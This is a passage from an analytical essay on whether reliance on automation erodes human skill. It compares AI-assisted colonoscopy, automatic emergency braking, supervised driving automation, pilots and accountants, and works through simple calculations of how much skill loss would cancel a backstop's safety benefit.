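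Like the 49% reduction in rear-end crashes with AEB, this gain already reflects any loss of care or skill that the backstop caused while it was available. Neither figure measures how well people would perform if the backstop failed or if they moved to a workplace or car without one. Dominitz and colleagues say the effect on doctors' own skills is still undetermined.

### A box on the screen and a brake that rarely acts

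Colonoscopy only partly tests the argument about cars. The doctor leads, as a driver with AEB does, but Premise 3 is about a backstop that rarely acts, and the AI adds marks throughout the examination. In a survey of doctors at the US facilities, half said that it produced too many false alarms, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* (2026). The AI is more like a collision warning that beeps several times on every trip, and it gives doctors constant opportunities to learn to wait for its marks.

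The AI also spots growths, which is the skill whose decline the researchers were measuring, whereas a driver with AEB still has to spot every car ahead.

Drivers also get clearer feedback on their lapses. A driver who notices a stopped car late gets a fright, but a doctor who overlooks an adenoma may never find out, so a doctor's standards should slip unnoticed more easily. For these three reasons, a real decline in Poland would not imply a similar decline among drivers with AEB. If even continuous prompting causes no lasting loss, as in Norway, that would be reassuring about AEB.

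### Pilots and accountants

Airline pilots are closer to supervising drivers, since the autopilot flies most of each trip. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) as evidence that automation weakens manual skill. In that study, 126 airline pilots flew an instrument approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, held their course less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. The comparison can't separate the effect of automation from the effect of flying infrequently, because long-haul pilots use more automation and also make fewer flights.

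*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) found that pilots' thinking skills had weakened more than their ability to handle the aircraft. Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their aircraft control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on did worse at these tasks.

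If drivers resemble pilots, someone who has supervised software for years would still be able to steer and brake, but might be slower to realize that the car in the next lane is about to pull out. A supervisor needs to recognize such hazards before steering or braking, because that is how they know when to take over.

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes accountants who had used an automated system for more than ten years. When it was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

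A separate problem is that people who rely on AI may never learn a skill in the first place. Lenharo also describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task and then took a quiz on it. Those who had used an AI assistant scored 50% on average, and the others scored 67%. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) quotes an editorial on the veterans' study that raises the same worry about trainee doctors, whose weaknesses AI might hide until someone switches it off.

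### The missing evidence on drivers

No study appears to have tested whether people drive worse by hand after years with AEB or supervised automation, or whether people who learned in cars with many driver aids are less able to manage without them. Dominitz raises the comparison with driving in GI & Hepatology News, but only asks whether drivers become too dependent on blind-spot indicators and back-up cameras.

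The Boston study of Volvo's Pilot Assist comes closest to the Polish design because it also recorded how people drove by hand during the month they had the automation. Their distraction while driving by hand showed no clear trend, but distraction measures attention rather than skill.

Crash records could help. Insurers know when a customer changes cars, so they could compare drivers who switch from a car with AEB to one without it against drivers of similar age and mileage who never had AEB. Fewer drivers are suitable for this comparison each year as AEB becomes standard.

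### How much skill loss cancels a backstop

Suppose a driver without help would have 100 crashes over a very long distance, and a backstop prevents half of them. If the driver's skill stays the same, 50 crashes remain. If years with the backstop double the driver's own errors, it prevents 100 of 200 potential crashes, leaving as many as the driver would have had before using it.

In general, a backstop with coverage $c$ stops being worthwhile when the driver's errors have multiplied by

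$$m = \frac{1}{1-c}.$$

At 20% coverage, an increase of a quarter is enough. At 80%, errors would have to increase fivefold.

This assumes that the backstop catches the same share of the new errors as of the old ones. If it catches none of the new errors, an increase in errors of only 50% adds 50 crashes and cancels the benefit.

AEB is especially vulnerable to this problem because it mainly prevents one kind of crash. Suppose 30 of the 100 crashes are rear-end collisions and AEB prevents half of those, leaving 85 crashes. If drivers then lost enough skill to raise every kind of crash by 18%, the total would return to about 100. The 49% figure would not reflect the rise in other crashes.

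The Polish figures allow a rough version of the same calculation, but it depends on the share of patients who really had adenomas, which nobody knows. If it was 40%, then before AI was introduced, doctors found no adenomas in 11.6 of every 100 patients examined who in fact had them. Afterwards, with the AI off, that number would have risen to 17.6, or 1.5 times as many. To make up for the increase, the AI had to prevent about a third of these misses, but turning it on reduced them only to 14.7, or by 16%. If 50% of patients had adenomas, the multiplier would be 1.3 instead of 1.5. These estimates take the drop in detection at face value, and the Norwegian and Japanese results are reasons not to.

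### When the person is needed only for the hardest moments

Suppose a person driving by hand meets 10,000 hazards and crashes 20 times. Ten crashes come from the 9,900 routine hazards and ten from the 100 hardest. A backstop with 50% coverage would cut the total to ten.

Supervised automation that handles every routine hazard but none of the hardest would also cut it to ten, if the supervisor were as capable and attentive as a driver. The result then depends entirely on how the supervisor does in those 100 moments:

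| Share of the hardest hazards the supervisor misses | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10% (as good as when driving) | 10 |
| 15% | 15 |
| 20% | 20 |
| 40% | 40 |

Once the supervisor misses 20% of the hardest hazards, the automation is no safer than driving by hand. The supervisor still handles four out of five of them, which might look like competent work. A smaller rise in misses would erase the benefit if more of the person's crashes came from hard hazards. If 15 of the 20 did, a rise of one third would be enough.

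Inattention reduces the same margin. If inattention while supervising already makes someone 1.5 times as likely to miss a hard hazard, lost skill can multiply their misses by only 1.33 before the benefit disappears. In this example, a driver with a backstop has a same-sized margin but will probably use less of it, because they still handle the 9,900 routine hazards themselves and get practice that the supervisor doesn't.

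As software improves, the supervisor's skill eventually matters less. If the software failed at only 15 of the 100 hardest hazards, a supervisor who caught none of those failures would have 15 crashes, still fewer than the 20 from driving by hand. Skill loss is therefore most dangerous in the middle range of software quality, which Templeton called the "valley of danger".

### Practice without the software

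Van de Sande and colleagues propose regular periods of work or simulation with the AI off, and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. Another letter recommends AI-off sessions for trainees. Neither letter includes a test of whether such sessions work. Mori told Lenharo that there is no established solution to skill loss.

The Polish study gives reason to doubt that regular unaided practice is enough to preserve skill. After AI arrived, the doctors did 47% of the counted examinations without it, far more than any practice schedule is likely to require. If AI caused the drop in unassisted detection, that much unaided work didn't prevent it. In Japan, where doctors also worked both with and without AI, unassisted detection did not fall. Unaided work may preserve a skill only if people find out what they missed, for example by having a second doctor review the video.

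Haslbeck and Hoermann found that pilots who had recently flown by hand flew more precisely, which indirectly supports practising without automation. But they compared pilots with different jobs and did not assign anyone extra practice, so we can't tell from their results how much practice would be enough. The US aviation regulator has encouraged airlines since 2013 to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow.

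Drivers with AEB practise on every trip without switching anything off. Someone who uses supervised automation could drive by hand one day a week, with AEB still on. That would keep up ordinary steering and judgement, but an hour on an empty motorway wouldn't prepare anyone for a stopped car at night. Airlines have pilots rehearse rare emergencies in simulators and check them regularly. Private drivers usually take one test, often before they have supervised a car that drives itself.
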